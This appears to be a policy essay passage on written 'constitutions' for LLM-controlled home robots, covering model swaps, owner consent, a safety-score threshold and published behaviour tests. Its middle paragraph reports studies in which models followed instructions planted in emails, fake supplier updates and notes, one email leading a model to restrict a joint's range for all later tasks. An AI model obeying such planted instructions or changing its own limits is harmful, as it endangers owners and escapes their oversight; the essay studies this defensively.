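A constitution is text that the software places in front of each request, so a company can rewrite it overnight without touching the robot. This is useful if somebody discovers a dangerous gap. But the company could also remove a rule that an owner relied on when she bought the robot, such as one that barred operators from entering her bathroom.

A company can change how a robot behaves without changing its rules, by replacing the model that runs it. When Sermanet and colleagues gave two models Asimov's Three Laws, Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers to the questions about injuries matched people's 87.6 per cent of the time and GPT-4 Turbo's 92.0 per cent. In Zhu and colleagues' simulations, both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Luna had the same safety policy, but Astra had no harmful runs while more than one in eight of Luna's were harmful. Switching to a cheaper model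 could matter more to a household than a new paragraph in the constitution, although the owner would see no change in the written rules.

Outsiders may also try to change the rules. Sun and Zhang planted false instructions in emails and fake updates from the robot's supplier, and the models usually followed them. One email led a model to reduce how far a joint could turn, a change that would have applied to every later task. Zhu and colleagues found that planted instructions seldom worked on the stronger models, but they placed theirs in the robot's surroundings, for example on a note or a tablet. Models may be more likely to follow an official-looking update than a note on the kitchen table. The model that controls the robot should therefore be unable to change its own limits.

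Companies should be free to install urgent safety fixes without asking, since an owner who ignores one endangers her guests. For other changes, they should explain what the robot will do differently, and they should get the owner's agreement before loosening a privacy setting. They should also repeat their safety tests whenever they replace the model. Agreement means little if refusing makes the robot stop working, so owners should be able to keep the old version for a reasonable time while still receiving security fixes.

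### Who writes the rules and who interprets them

Even with written rules, someone has to decide values in advance. In Google's case, an AI model proposed the rules, researchers chose how to combine them, and human votes determined what counted as a good result. The pictures came from homes and offices that Google's researchers had recorded, and the injury reports came from American hospitals. Sermanet and colleagues want people to review and edit a constitution before using it, and they expect the rules to vary with law and culture. A factory might want its robots to freeze whenever a person comes near, but a hospital robot that did this would be useless.

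The model that interprets the text then makes much of the decision. Families who eat eggs and families who don't could all accept a rule against harming living things, and learn how the robot interprets the rule only when it makes breakfast. The success of two lines about being a good person also suggests this, because such a short text leaves nearly all the moral judgement to the model's training.

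Some of the decision isn't in the text at all. In Zhu and colleagues' system, the checking model gives each proposed action a safety score, *s*, between 0 and 1. The robot may go ahead only if

s > τ

where τ is a threshold that the designers choose. If carrying a cup of tea past a sleeping baby scores 0.7, the robot does it at a threshold of 0.6 and refuses at 0.8. An owner who read every word of the policy still wouldn't know which.

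The rules do make the problem easier to deal with, because an owner can object to a sentence about fragile items and the company can correct it. Nobody can do that with a preference hidden in a model's training. But reading the rules isn't enough to predict the robot's behaviour, so a company that sells a home robot should also publish how the robot behaves in a few dozen ordinary scenes, including a hot bath, a guest in the hallway and a child asking for the scissors. It should publish new results after every major update.
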